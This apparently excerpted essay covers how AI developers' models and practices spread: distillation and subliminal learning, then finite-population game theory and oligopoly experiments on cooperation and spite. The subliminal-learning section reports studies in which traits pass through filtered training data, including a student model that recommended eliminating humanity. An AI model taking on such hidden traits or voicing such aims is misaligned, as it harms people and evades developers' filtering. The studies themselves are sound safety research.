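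*Distillation* is the most direct way for one model to shape another. A developer trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, which can be the teacher's text or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Developers commonly use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but they can also distill another company's model. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a paper on how students inherit their teachers' biases, reports that distillation was an important part of training DeepSeek's model and that OpenAI alleges ChatGPT was a teacher.

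A student model can pick up any habit that shows in its teacher's outputs. If ChatGPT asks for permission before deleting a file, a model trained on enough of its answers will probably ask too. A developer that wants the teacher's skill without the habit could try to remove those answers from the training data, but experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that this does not always work.

### Subliminal learning

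Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls, then used the numbers to train a student built from the same underlying model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Harmful traits also passed to students. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student recommended eliminating humanity.

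Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave, which relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows:

1. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ, which makes it prefer owls.
2. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. The matrix J describes how much each output responds to each weight.
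3. Training reduces the squared difference between the outputs. Its first step changes the student's weights by η × JᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive step size.
4. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|², which cannot be negative.

If the student moves at all, it therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, even though the prompts are only about numbers. A student with different starting weights can match the same numbers through quite different changes, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to prefer owls.

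Several later experiments fit this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer for three animals, in both directions, between an OLMo and a Qwen model, which come from different developers. With OLMo as the teacher, the share of the Qwen student's answers that named tigers fell from 8.4% before training to 2.6% after. The largest increase in the six tests was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and the paper concludes that no transfer occurred. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether students learned to count letters when trained on a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions. In the best setup, a student using the same Qwen model as the teacher improved by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8% accuracy. A Nemotron student stayed at 9.5%, about where it began, although direct training on the task raised it to 80.9%.

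Tang and colleagues still found some transfer between models with different starting weights. They trained many student models on number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference for any animal. The table shows how often a student preferred its teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical increase in preference in those cases.

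| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely produce so many runs above the controls, so the effect does not strictly require teacher and student to share starting weights. But it is usually much weaker when they don't, and these models are far smaller than commercial ones. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students built on the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. Rivals seldom have access to a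 closed model's full probabilities, so learning from probabilities matters most within a company and for open-weight models.

Subliminal learning is fragile even between copies of the same model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen student that named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions it had seen in training, but in only 12.9% without them. They found the effect with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a model, but it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, likewise report that it is typically absent under full retraining, and they also find that more data strengthens it. Tang and colleagues did obtain it under full retraining in a small Pythia model, so the training method seems to affect the strength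 of transfer but not whether it can occur. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models with the original method, and none for the more complex idea that AI is superior to humans.

So far, hidden transfer looks like a risk mainly within a lineage. A developer that trains its next model on the outputs of the current one may pass on a trait it tried to filter out, so the new model resembles the current one more closely than the developer intends. The same may happen between two companies that build on the same open-weight model, since their models share starting weights. Between companies that train their models separately, traits probably pass more through the visible content of outputs than through hidden transfer. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry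 more meaning than numbers.

### When five lineages behave as fewer

Some transfer between the five developers is necessary for them to form one population. If no developer ever copied another, failed, or lost resources to a rival, the five lineages would remain separate, and no habit could spread from one to the rest. But if developers copy from only a few sources, there are fewer independent lineages.

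If B and C train their next models on A's outputs, while D and E use only their own, A becomes the source of three of the five lineages for any habit that distillation passes on. The shares are 60, 20 and 20%, so the effective number of sources in that round is 1/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 2.3. The advantage at which selection begins to outweigh drift rises from 20% to about 44%. A single decision also has more influence. If the head of A requires A's models to ask for permission, and B's and C's models pick up the habit from those outputs, the share of developers with the trait rises by 60 percentage points instead of 20.

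The reduction applies only to traits that companies copy from one another. B and C may copy how A's model writes code but not its habit of asking for permission. They cannot easily copy A's criterion for choosing among candidates, because A keeps it private and the outputs reveal it only indirectly. The same five companies can therefore count as two lineages for coding style but five for how they select their models.

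## What does evolutionary stability mean in a population of five?

In the formulas so far, a trait has the same advantage however many developers have it. The classical concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) covers practices whose benefit depends on how many others follow them, but it assumes that a newcomer with a different strategy is so rare that residents almost never meet it. Among five competitors, a single newcomer is one of each resident's four rivals.

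Nowak and colleagues propose a version of the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) for a population of N competitors, called ESS_N. To qualify, a strategy must pass two tests. A lone newcomer using a different strategy must earn less than the residents, and its chance of taking over must be below 1/N, the chance it would have if selection favored neither strategy. The two tests can give different answers because a newcomer that does badly alone may do well once others use its strategy.

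### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Their main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. For developers, a round could be an exchange of accident reports, in which defecting means sending nothing useful. The strategy *always-defect* never cooperates. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

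Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat loses the first round, and then both defect. Tit-for-tat ends up with 0 + 9 = 9 and the defector with 5 + 9 = 14. The model labels these four payoffs a, b, c and d:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | a = 30 | b = 9 |
| Always-defect earns | c = 14 | d = 10 |

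In the classical theory both strategies are ESSs, because each earns more against itself than the other does against it (a > c and d > b). Which one wins depends on whether the share of tit-for-tat players is above or below the invasion barrier

x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d) = 1/17, or about 6%.

A lone tit-for-tat developer among five makes up 20% of the population. That is far above the barrier, so according to the replicator equation, tit-for-tat should spread.

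In fact it starts at a disadvantage, because it cannot play against itself. It meets four defectors and earns 9 from each. Each defector meets it once and three other defectors, for an average of (14 + 3 × 10)/4 = 11. With i tit-for-tat players among N, the average earnings are

- tit-for-tat: F = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1)
- always-defect: G = [c × i + d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

| Tit-for-tat developers among five | Tit-for-tat earns | Always-defect earns |
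|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 14.25 | 12 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 13 |
| 4 | 24.75 | 14 |

So the lone cooperator needs luck only once. If a second developer takes up tit-for-tat before the first one drops it, selection favors the strategy from then on.

How much these earnings matter depends on the intensity of selection, w. In this model, a competitor's fitness is 1 − w + w × (average earnings), so payoffs have no effect at w = 0 and determine fitness completely at w = 1. The chance of takeover comes from the same kind of sum as for a constant advantage, except that the ratio 1/r now changes with the number of carriers. Write q₁ for the fitness of always-defect divided by that of tit-for-tat when there is one tit-for-tat player, q₂ for the ratio when there are two, and so on. For five competitors,

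ρ = 1 / (1 + q₁ + q₁q₂ + q₁q₂q₃ + q₁q₂q₃q₄).

With w = 0.01, the four ratios are 1.019, 0.980, 0.945 and 0.913, the sum is 4.82, and the lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.207.

### The two conditions for ESS_N

Under weak selection, always-defect is an ESS_N against tit-for-tat if

1. b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2), and
2. a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

The first condition compares the total earnings of a single newcomer with those of each resident. The newcomer plays N − 1 residents, while each resident plays the newcomer and N − 2 other residents. With ten rounds and five competitors, the newcomer earns 36 and each resident earns 44, so always-defect meets the condition.

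The second condition is the takeover test, and its odd-looking coefficients come from the formula for ρ. When w is small, each product of ratios is roughly 1 plus w times the sum of the earnings gaps G − F up to that point. The gap with one carrier appears in all four products, the gap with two carriers in three of them, the next in two and the last in one. Tit-for-tat therefore takes over more often than a neutral newcomer if

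4(F₁ − G₁) + 3(F₂ − G₂) + 2(F₃ − G₃) + (F₄ − G₄) > 0.

Here the sum is −8 + 6.75 + 13 + 10.75 = 22.5. The cooperator's early loss has the largest weight, but its later gains add up to more. If we write the earnings in terms of a, b, c and d, this inequality becomes the second condition with the sign reversed. For N = 5, always-defect meets that condition if a + 3b < 2c + 2d. The left side is 57 and the right side is 48, so it fails.

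With the roles reversed, tit-for-tat passes both tests. The classical theory counts both strategies as stable, but among five competitors only tit-for-tat is.

### The one-third rule

As N grows, dividing the second condition by N reduces it to a + 2b < c + 2d, which means that newcomers earn less than residents when newcomers make up one third of the population. If they earn more at that point, selection favours their takeover. When both strategies are ESSs in the classical sense, this happens exactly when the invasion barrier is below 1/3.

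Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explain where the third comes from. They follow a neutral newcomer's type from its first appearance until it takes over or dies out, and count only the steps that change its numbers. On average, 2(N − i)/N of these steps occur while there are i carriers. Among five competitors, that makes 1.6 steps with one carrier, 1.2 with two, 0.8 with three and 0.4 with four. Most attempts fail early, so the early stages weigh more. These are the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 again. In a large population, the weight of a share x is proportional to 1 − x, and the average share is

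∫x(1 − x)dx / ∫(1 − x)dx = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Over a whole attempt, one third of anybody's opponents are therefore newcomers and two thirds are residents.

That average doesn't hold in a population of five, again because nobody meets itself. With the same weights, newcomers face their own type in only a quarter of their games, while residents face newcomers in half of theirs. Because the two types face different mixes of opponents, they can't be compared at a single share of newcomers.

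The difference is large enough to change predictions. For n expected rounds, the payoffs are a = 3n, b = n − 1, c = n + 4 and d = n, and the invasion barrier is 1/(2n − 3). The one-third rule then requires more than three rounds, while the exact condition for a population of N requires more than (6N + 3)/(2N − 4).

| Competitors | Rounds above which weak selection favours tit-for-tat's takeover |
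|---|---|
| 2 | none suffice |
| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| Very many | 3 |

In this game, selection favours the cooperator among five competitors only if the barrier is below 1/8, rather than the 1/3 given by the one-third rule. The rule therefore wrongly predicts that selection favours the cooperator when two developers expect to deal with each other five times. The exact condition requires more than 5.5 rounds, or more than 6.75 if one of the five developers leaves.

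Nowak and colleagues find that, unless selection is extremely weak, tit-for-tat does best in populations of intermediate size. In very large populations, it stays rare for so long that its early disadvantage usually drives it extinct.

### A failed test and a 20.7% chance

The test depends only on whether the chance of takeover is above or below 1/N, and among five competitors it can be very close to that threshold. With w = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over 19.9% of the time if there are five rounds, so always-defect counts as stable, but 20.7% of the time if there are ten, which makes it unstable. In both cases about four out of five lone cooperators disappear. A fixed advantage of just under 2% would give the same chance of takeover as the ten-round game, and this is about a tenth of the 20% advantage at which selection starts to matter among five.

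Stronger selection helps the cooperator less than one might expect:

| Intensity of selection w | Lone tit-for-tat takes over | Lone defector takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 0.207 | 0.179 |
| 0.1 | 0.226 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.090 |

These figures are for ten rounds. A higher w increases both the cooperator's initial disadvantage and its later advantage, and these largely cancel out. A defector that enters a group of cooperators earns less than they do until only one cooperator is left, so selection works against it at every step but the last. Stability here mostly means that an established group of cooperators is harder to break up. Even so, at w = 1 a lone defector would break up one group in eleven.

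A classical ESS offers more protection in large populations. Nowak and colleagues show that if a strategy earns strictly more against itself than a newcomer earns against it, the newcomer's chance of taking over falls towards zero as N grows, provided w stays fixed.

### The stable strategy can change with N

Two examples from the same paper show how much the classical and finite definitions can differ. In the first, both strategies are classical ESSs. With up to 12 competitors, only the second strategy is an ESS_N, between 12 and 53 both are, and from 53 on only the first is. In the other example, the first strategy is the only ESS_N with up to 17 competitors, even though it should disappear in an infinite population, where the second earns more at every mix. The second becomes the only ESS_N at 22 competitors.

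Nowak and colleagues conclude that in small populations, being a classical ESS is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an ESS_N. Always-defect in the ten-round game is a classical ESS but not an ESS_N, and the losing strategy in the second example is an ESS_N but not a classical ESS. In large populations, being a classical ESS is necessary but still not sufficient, because selection may favour a newcomer that gets past a low barrier.

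Taylor and colleagues identify every possible relation between two strategies. Infinite populations allow three: one strategy dominates, each resists the other, or both coexist. Finite populations allow eight, because whether a newcomer can invade (earn more than the residents while it is the only one of its kind) no longer determines whether selection favours its takeover.

| Which strategy can invade the other? | Which takeovers does selection favour? | Scenarios |
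|---|---|---|
| Only A | A replacing B | 1 |
| Only B | B replacing A | 1 |
| Both | A replacing B, B replacing A, or both | 3 |
| Neither | A replacing B, B replacing A, or neither | 3 |

With five competitors, the tit-for-tat game passes through four of the eight cases as the number of rounds grows. Under weak selection, always-defect can invade tit-for-tat and is favoured to replace it below about 2.8 rounds, and tit-for-tat has neither advantage. Between 2.8 and 3.5 rounds, neither strategy can invade, but selection still favours always-defect replacing tit-for-tat. From 3.5 to 5.5 rounds, selection opposes either strategy replacing the other, and above 5.5 it favours tit-for-tat replacing always-defect. Classical theory has only one change in this range, at two rounds, where tit-for-tat becomes an ESS.

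An ESS_N need not be the more common strategy in the long run either. At five rounds and w = 0.01, always-defect is an ESS_5, but a lone tit-for-tat player takes over the population 19.9% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a lone defector. If new variants are rare and each strategy is equally likely to give rise to the other, the population would play tit-for-tat slightly more of the time than always-defect.

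Taylor and colleagues set fitness equal to payoff, so their examples do not depend on weak selection. Three of them, calculated for five competitors, compare with the infinite case as follows:

| Payoffs a, b, c, d | Infinite population | Lone A takes over among five | Lone B takes over among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 1.02, 3, 1 | A dominates | 11% | 29% |
| 2.9, 1.8, 2.2, 2 | Each resists the other | 19% | 17% |
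| 1.9, 1.1, 2, 1 | Lasting mix, half A and half B | 15% | 27% |

In the first game, selection favours B up to 21 competitors, even though A earns more against either opponent and a forecaster who looked only at the payoffs would predict A. This happens because A gives its opponents about 3, while B gives them about 1. A player using A cannot be its own opponent, so that benefit goes disproportionately to its rivals. When there are few competitors, B gains by leaving its rivals poorer. A is favoured by every measure only from 102 competitors.

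### Does a stable mix survive?

The third game has the structure of *hawk-dove*, a standard model of conflict in which an aggressive type and a yielding type each do best when rare. Suppose two of the five developers start with A and three with B. In Taylor and colleagues' process, the mix lasts about 14.3 steps on average before one type is gone, compared with 14.6 without any selection. The advantage of being rare, which should keep the two types in balance, therefore does not measurably help preserve both among five developers.

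Researchers disagreed about how badly such predictions fail in somewhat larger groups. In *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies in small populations* (1998), Fogel, Andrews and Fogel objected that an ESS assumes an infinite population and players who receive average payoffs, and that neither assumption holds in nature. Their hawk-dove simulations departed from the predicted ESS by statistically significant amounts. The team concluded that evolutionary game theory loses its predictive power in finite populations, according to Ficici and Pollack in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*. Ficici and Pollack re-examined the question and, according to Taylor and colleagues, found that finite- and infinite-population models make fairly similar predictions.

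The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a failure. With enough simulation runs, almost any deviation becomes statistically significant, however small. The eight scenarios suggest that neither side can be right for every game and population size. In the third game above, selection favours both takeovers when there are 30 to 649 competitors, which corresponds to the lasting mix of the classical theory. With 10 or fewer, it favours B.

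### Cycles when new variants keep appearing

The examples so far had two strategies and a single newcomer. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, add *always-cooperate* and let new variants keep appearing. Always-defect is then the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy does against it. On the classical view the population should settle there. In their finite populations it cycles instead:

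1. Always-defect gives way to tit-for-tat, as in the ten-round game.
2. Among tit-for-tat players everybody cooperates, so always-cooperate earns exactly as much and can spread by drift.
3. Once everyone cooperates unconditionally, a defector earns far more than the rest and takes over.

Surprisingly, the population can spend almost all its time on tit-for-tat, even though tit-for-tat is not a strict Nash equilibrium. The second step depends on chance alone and can be much slower than the others.

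With five competitors, this step is fast. A lone unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players takes over 20% of the time, which is almost as often as tit-for-tat replaces always-defect. Suppose new variants are so rare that one disappears or takes over before the next arrives, and that each of the other two strategies is equally likely to appear. With ten rounds, five developers would divide their time like this:

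| Intensity of selection w | All defect | All play tit-for-tat | All cooperate unconditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 45% | 44% | 11% |

At w = 0.01 the cycle would be hard to recognise, because for every four moves from always-defect to tit-for-tat, about three go the other way. An observer who saw the industry move from defection to tit-for-tat and then to unconditional cooperation might take it for moral progress, but the same model also produces the reverse.

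*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) shows that chance can keep cooperation and defection rising and falling even where the equations for an infinite population predict a fixed mix. In those equations the oscillations shrink and soon die out, but in a finite population random births and deaths keep setting off new ones. The method treats chance as a correction that shrinks as the population grows, so it is better suited to hundreds of competitors than to five.

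The cycles also depend on which new variants appear. Most models let any strategy turn into any other with equal probability. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replace this assumption with other reasonable ones and find less cooperation, both in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game where players can punish freeloaders. In the calculation for five developers at w = 0.01, the time spent on always-defect rises from 40% to 65% if no defecting developer ever thinks of trying tit-for-tat and everything else stays the same. Companies try the variants their leaders think of and approve, and there is no reason to expect these to be a random sample.

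### How weak, how many, how rare

Whether a strategy counts as stable can depend on how strong selection is. Ohtsuki and colleagues derive the one-third rule for N × w far below 1, and note that as selection strengthens, the barrier facing a newcomer must be ever lower for selection to favour it. This is easy to see in the pairwise comparison model, in which developers imitate rivals that earn more. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) use this model in *Stochastic dynamics of invasion and fixation* because a single parameter covers the range from weak to strong selection.

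In the ten-round game, a lone tit-for-tat developer earns 2 less than its rivals on average. Whether it can still take over depends on w, the term in the imitation formula that reflects how clearly developers see what their rivals earn. With w = 0.1, tit-for-tat takes over in 26% of cases, and always-defect fails the stability test. With w = 1, it takes over in 11%, and always-defect passes. When w is low, some developers copy the lone cooperator by mistake because they can't see clearly that it is behind, and this gives it the partner it needs. Few make that mistake when w is high. Nobody has measured w for AI developers, so we can't say whether always-defect is stable among five of them.

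With more than two strategies, an ESS_N must pass both tests against each alternative separately. But a company's alternatives are open-ended, so a strategy that beats every known rival may fail against one that a new leader invents. Pairwise tests also cannot reveal a cycle, because a cycle involves at least three strategies.

The assumption that new variants are rare is probably the least realistic for AI. A neutral newcomer among five takes about 10.4 steps on average to take over or disappear. If the developers together release 30 versions a year, and one release in ten copies another developer's practice, those steps take about three and a half years. Developers try many new practices in that time, so several newcomers would usually be competing at once. The population would then rarely consist of a single type, so no fixation probability would describe it fully.

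## Does having few rivals make cooperation easier or harder?

Selection can favour tit-for-tat among five competitors, but never between two, however many rounds they play. Nowak and colleagues explain that helping a competitor is a significant disadvantage in a very small population. If there are only two developers, one that helps the other is helping its only rival. Yet everyday experience suggests that five companies whose leaders know each other should find it easier to keep an agreement than five hundred would. Economists have studied both arguments for decades, mostly in markets where a few firms decide how much to produce.

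### Relative success and spite

A type spreads if it earns more than its rivals, even if everyone earns less than before. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) to finite populations. It requires a lone deviator to earn less than the others earn in its presence, which is also the first test for an ESS_N. A strategy meets this condition if it maximises a player's own payoff minus the average payoff of the others.

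Suppose A, one of five AI developers, can spend $1 million on a lawsuit that harms developer B. B's loss lowers the average of A's four rivals by a quarter of that loss, so A gains ground on that average if B loses more than $4 million. With N competitors, B must lose more than N − 1 times what A spends, which is $49 million with fifty competitors and only $1 million with two. Biologists call it *spite* when an actor harms itself in order to harm others more. Helping a rival also sets A back more when there are few competitors. If A spends $1 million on help worth $4 million to B, A loses $2 million relative to its average rival among five competitors, but only $1.08 million among fifty.

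### A market with five firms

Some actions harm all rivals at once. Suppose five firms sell the same product, and the price minus the cost per unit is 60 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm that sells q units earns q × (60 − Q). For AI developers, a unit could be an amount of computing capacity they rent out.

If the five firms maximise their joint profit, Q × (60 − Q), they produce 30 units in total, or 6 each. In a Nash equilibrium, each firm maximises its own profit given what the others produce. When the other four produce 10 units each, a firm that produces q units earns q × (20 − q), which is highest at q = 10, so in equilibrium all five produce 10.

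If each firm instead maximises its profit minus the average profit of the others, it maximises

(q − average output of the others) × (60 − Q).

A small increase in q makes the first bracket larger and the second smaller. When all firms produce the same amount, the first bracket is zero, so the fall in price does not hurt the firm relative to its rivals. The firm therefore gains by expanding as long as the price is above cost, and firms keep expanding until each produces 12 units.

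| What each firm maximises | Output per firm | Price minus cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| Its own profit | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Its profit relative to the others | 12 | 0 | 0 |

If one of five firms raises its output from 10 to 12 while the others stay at 10, its profit falls from 100 to 96, but each rival's profit falls from 100 to 80. Once all five produce 12, a firm that cuts back to 6 raises its profit from 0 to 36, but each rival then earns 72.

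Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, uses this kind of spite to challenge the economist Milton Friedman's conjecture that profit maximisation adequately summarises what firms need to survive. Schaffer shows that the conjecture can fail when firms are large enough to influence the price. A spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximised its profit, but more likely than its competitors.

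Spite destroys the most profit when there are few firms, because they have more profit to lose. In this market's Nash equilibrium, total profit is 800 with two firms, 500 with five and 69 with fifty. When firms compete for relative profit, each of these totals falls to zero.

Schaffer's condition gives the direction of selection but not its strength. All firms in the example face the same price, so their profits are proportional to their outputs, and a firm that produces 12 earns 1.2 times as much as one that produces 10. If fitness equals profit, this 20% advantage equals the 1/N threshold for five competitors, and when a lone firm goes back to producing 10, its choice still has a 13% chance of spreading to the whole industry. If new variants are rare and equally likely in both directions, the industry would spend about a third of its time at 10.

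Among five developers, luck can therefore preserve mild restraint. It would rarely preserve an output of 6, which earns a firm only half as much as a rival producing 12.

### Imitating the most successful firm

Firms can reach the same outcome without any of them failing or intending harm. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) studies firms that copy whichever output earned the most in the previous round. Not every firm revises its output each round, and occasionally one deviates by mistake or as an experiment. If these deviations are rare enough, the firms spend almost all their time at the *Walrasian* outcome, where the price equals cost. In the example, each firm produces 12 units at this outcome.

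Suppose all five firms produce 6 and one tries 12. It earns 288 while the others earn 144, so they copy it, and everyone's profit drops to zero. One firm experimenting alone cannot undo this. If it cuts its output to 6, its rivals earn twice as much as it does, so it copies them and returns to 12. If it raises its output to 13, it loses 13 while the others lose 12, so it also returns to 12.

Leaving the Walrasian outcome takes at least two simultaneous experiments. If one firm jumps to 20 while another drops to 6, the price falls below cost, and the firm producing 6 loses the least. The others then copy it, and all five produce 6. But if each firm experiments independently once in a hundred rounds, any given pair experiments in the same round only once in ten thousand rounds. The industry therefore enters the Walrasian outcome much more often than it leaves.

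In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) attribute this result to imitators seeing that the largest firm earns the most but ignoring that their own expansion will lower the price.

Small changes to the model can remove the result. In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* (2001), Alós-Ferrer finds that firms that remember earlier rounds can settle anywhere between the Nash and the Walrasian output. A firm that remembers earning 100 at an output of 10 has no reason to copy a rival that earns 96 at 12. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues show in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (2010) that the theorem also fails if firms' costs differ even slightly, although the Walrasian outcome still predicted behaviour well in their experiments.

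Whom a firm copies also matters. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) compares firms that copy their direct rivals with firms that copy their counterparts in other markets. If one of five firms raises its output from 10 to 12, its rivals see that it earns 96 while they earn 80, so they copy it. A firm in a separate market where everyone still produces 10 earns 100, so it does not copy the change. The model therefore predicts Walrasian output when firms copy rivals and Nash output when they copy counterparts elsewhere. AI developers sell to much the same customers around the world, so most of the companies they could learn from are also their rivals.

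### Retaliation and monitoring

Firms that plan ahead can do better than imitators. Suppose the five firms agree to produce 6 each, and all will permanently go back to 10 if anyone cheats. The most profitable way to cheat is to produce 18, which earns 324 in that round instead of 180. After that, the cheater earns 100 per round.

Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. It is low if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Keeping the agreement pays if

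180/(1 − δ) ≥ 324 + 100 × δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.64. With two firms the threshold is 0.53, with ten it is 0.75, and with fifty it is 0.93. By this measure, having few rivals makes cooperation easier.

The calculation assumes that the others notice cheating immediately. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's main difficulty is detecting members who secretly cut their prices, and that this gets harder as the number of sellers grows. If the cheater in the example goes undetected for four rounds, δ must be at least 0.90 instead of 0.64. Five AI developers could therefore sustain an agreement about release dates, which everyone can see, more easily than one about how thoroughly they test their models internally.

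The threat of retaliation also deters only firms that care about their absolute profit. While everyone cooperates, no firm is ahead. A cheater that produces 18 earns 216 more than each rival in that round. When all five go back to 10, they earn equal profits again, so the cheater has lost nothing relative to its rivals. To deter a leader who mainly wants to be ahead, the other firms would have to hurt that leader's firm more than themselves, for instance by shutting it out of shared research.

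### The laboratory evidence

In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) reviewed earlier market experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same conditions. They found some collusion between two firms, while three tended to produce about the Nash output. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the Nash output or more. Later results are mostly similar. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, one later team replicated the difference between two and four firms, and another found that output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two.

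*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999), an earlier experiment by the same three economists, tested how firms' information affects their output. Groups of four participants played 40 rounds in a market where the total Nash output was 79.2 and the Walrasian output 99. Groups that knew the demand and costs but saw only their rivals' combined output produced an average of 82.6 over the last 20 rounds. Groups that also saw each rival's output and profit produced 91.6. Groups that saw their rivals' results but did not know the demand and costs produced 96.4, excluding one group with extreme behaviour. Some participants cut their output to try to start cooperation, but gave up after the others exploited this.

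These results complicate Stigler's argument, because the information that exposes a cheater can also show the others whom to copy. Public rankings of AI models may have the same drawback, since they show which developer is ahead but not whether all of them would be better off slowing down.

Apesteguia and colleagues tested imitation with 162 participants in three-firm markets. They formed new groups at random in each of the 60 rounds, so participants had little chance to reward or punish a particular rival. The Nash output was 30 per firm and the Walrasian output was 40. Participants produced 32.96 on average when they saw their direct rivals' results, 30.32 when they saw only the results of people in the same role in other groups, and 31.71 when they saw both. This order matches the theory, but the differences are much smaller than in simulations. Simulated imitators produced 37.7 when they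 copied direct rivals and 30.3 when they copied people in other groups. Participants repeated an output they had just observed in 58 to 73% of their decisions, depending on the information they had, so imitation explains only part of their behavior.

Most such experiments last about 50 rounds. Friedman and colleagues ran theirs for 1,200 four-second rounds and showed participants every rival's output and profit after each one. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment with two and four firms in *From Imitation to Collusion* (2015). The table gives the median output per firm for Friedman and colleagues and the average for Oechssler and colleagues.

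| Experiment | Joint-profit output | Nash output | Walrasian output | First 50 rounds | Last 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, two firms | 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 4.54 | 0.28 |
| Friedman and colleagues, three firms | 0.1 | 2.67 | 4 | 3.46 | 2.08 |
| Oechssler and colleagues, two firms | 24.75 | 33 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 29.3 |
| Oechssler and colleagues, four firms | 12.4 | 19.8 | 24.75 | 29.1 | 22.2 |

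In all four cases, the firms began above the Nash output and later cut back, but only groups of two or three went below it. Three of the six pairs studied by Oechssler and colleagues kept to the joint-profit output. None of their six groups of four did so permanently, although one came close around round 800.

Friedman and colleagues find that participants at first copied the most profitable rival and later moved towards the average output of the others. Matching the average works as a simple form of reciprocity. If one firm expands, the others soon expand too, so it gains little by cheating, and if it cuts back, they do too. Participants also tended to continue changes that had raised their profit and reverse those that had lowered it. They never learned which output would have been best against their rivals' current outputs, so this cooperation did not require sophisticated planning.

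The experiments suggest that the difference between three and four AI developers matters most for cooperation. Only three developers have held the capability record since GPT-4, but looser criteria give a count of four to nine. Tacit cooperation is plausible if the stricter count is the relevant one, but laboratory results for groups of five are discouraging.

Developers release models too slowly to learn by trial and error as the participants did. If each new model version counts as a round and a developer releases one every two months, 50 rounds take more than eight years and 1,200 take two centuries. But Oechssler and colleagues told their participants not to talk and never revealed who was in which group, whereas the heads of AI companies know each other, can negotiate, and can work out in advance where a price war would lead. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence of whether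 cooperation arises by itself among five firms than of whether their leaders could agree on it.

### When rivals can fail

If no firm can fail and none copies another, spite only costs a firm money. It can become profitable if it drives a rival out of business. When one of the five firms in the example closes and nobody replaces it, the Nash profit of each remaining firm rises from 100 to 144. Suppose a firm produces 12 instead of 10 for ten rounds, which costs it 4 per round and each rival 20. If this ruins one rival, the firm has lost 40 in total and will earn 44 more in every later round. Even a firm that cares only about its absolute profit may then want to harm its rivals, although it would prefer that another firm paid for the attack, since all the survivors gain equally.

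Aggression can be profitable even if no firm goes out of business, as long as the rivals back down. In the 1999 experiment, one participant repeatedly raised output to the maximum until the others cut theirs, and then earned almost as much as a monopolist.

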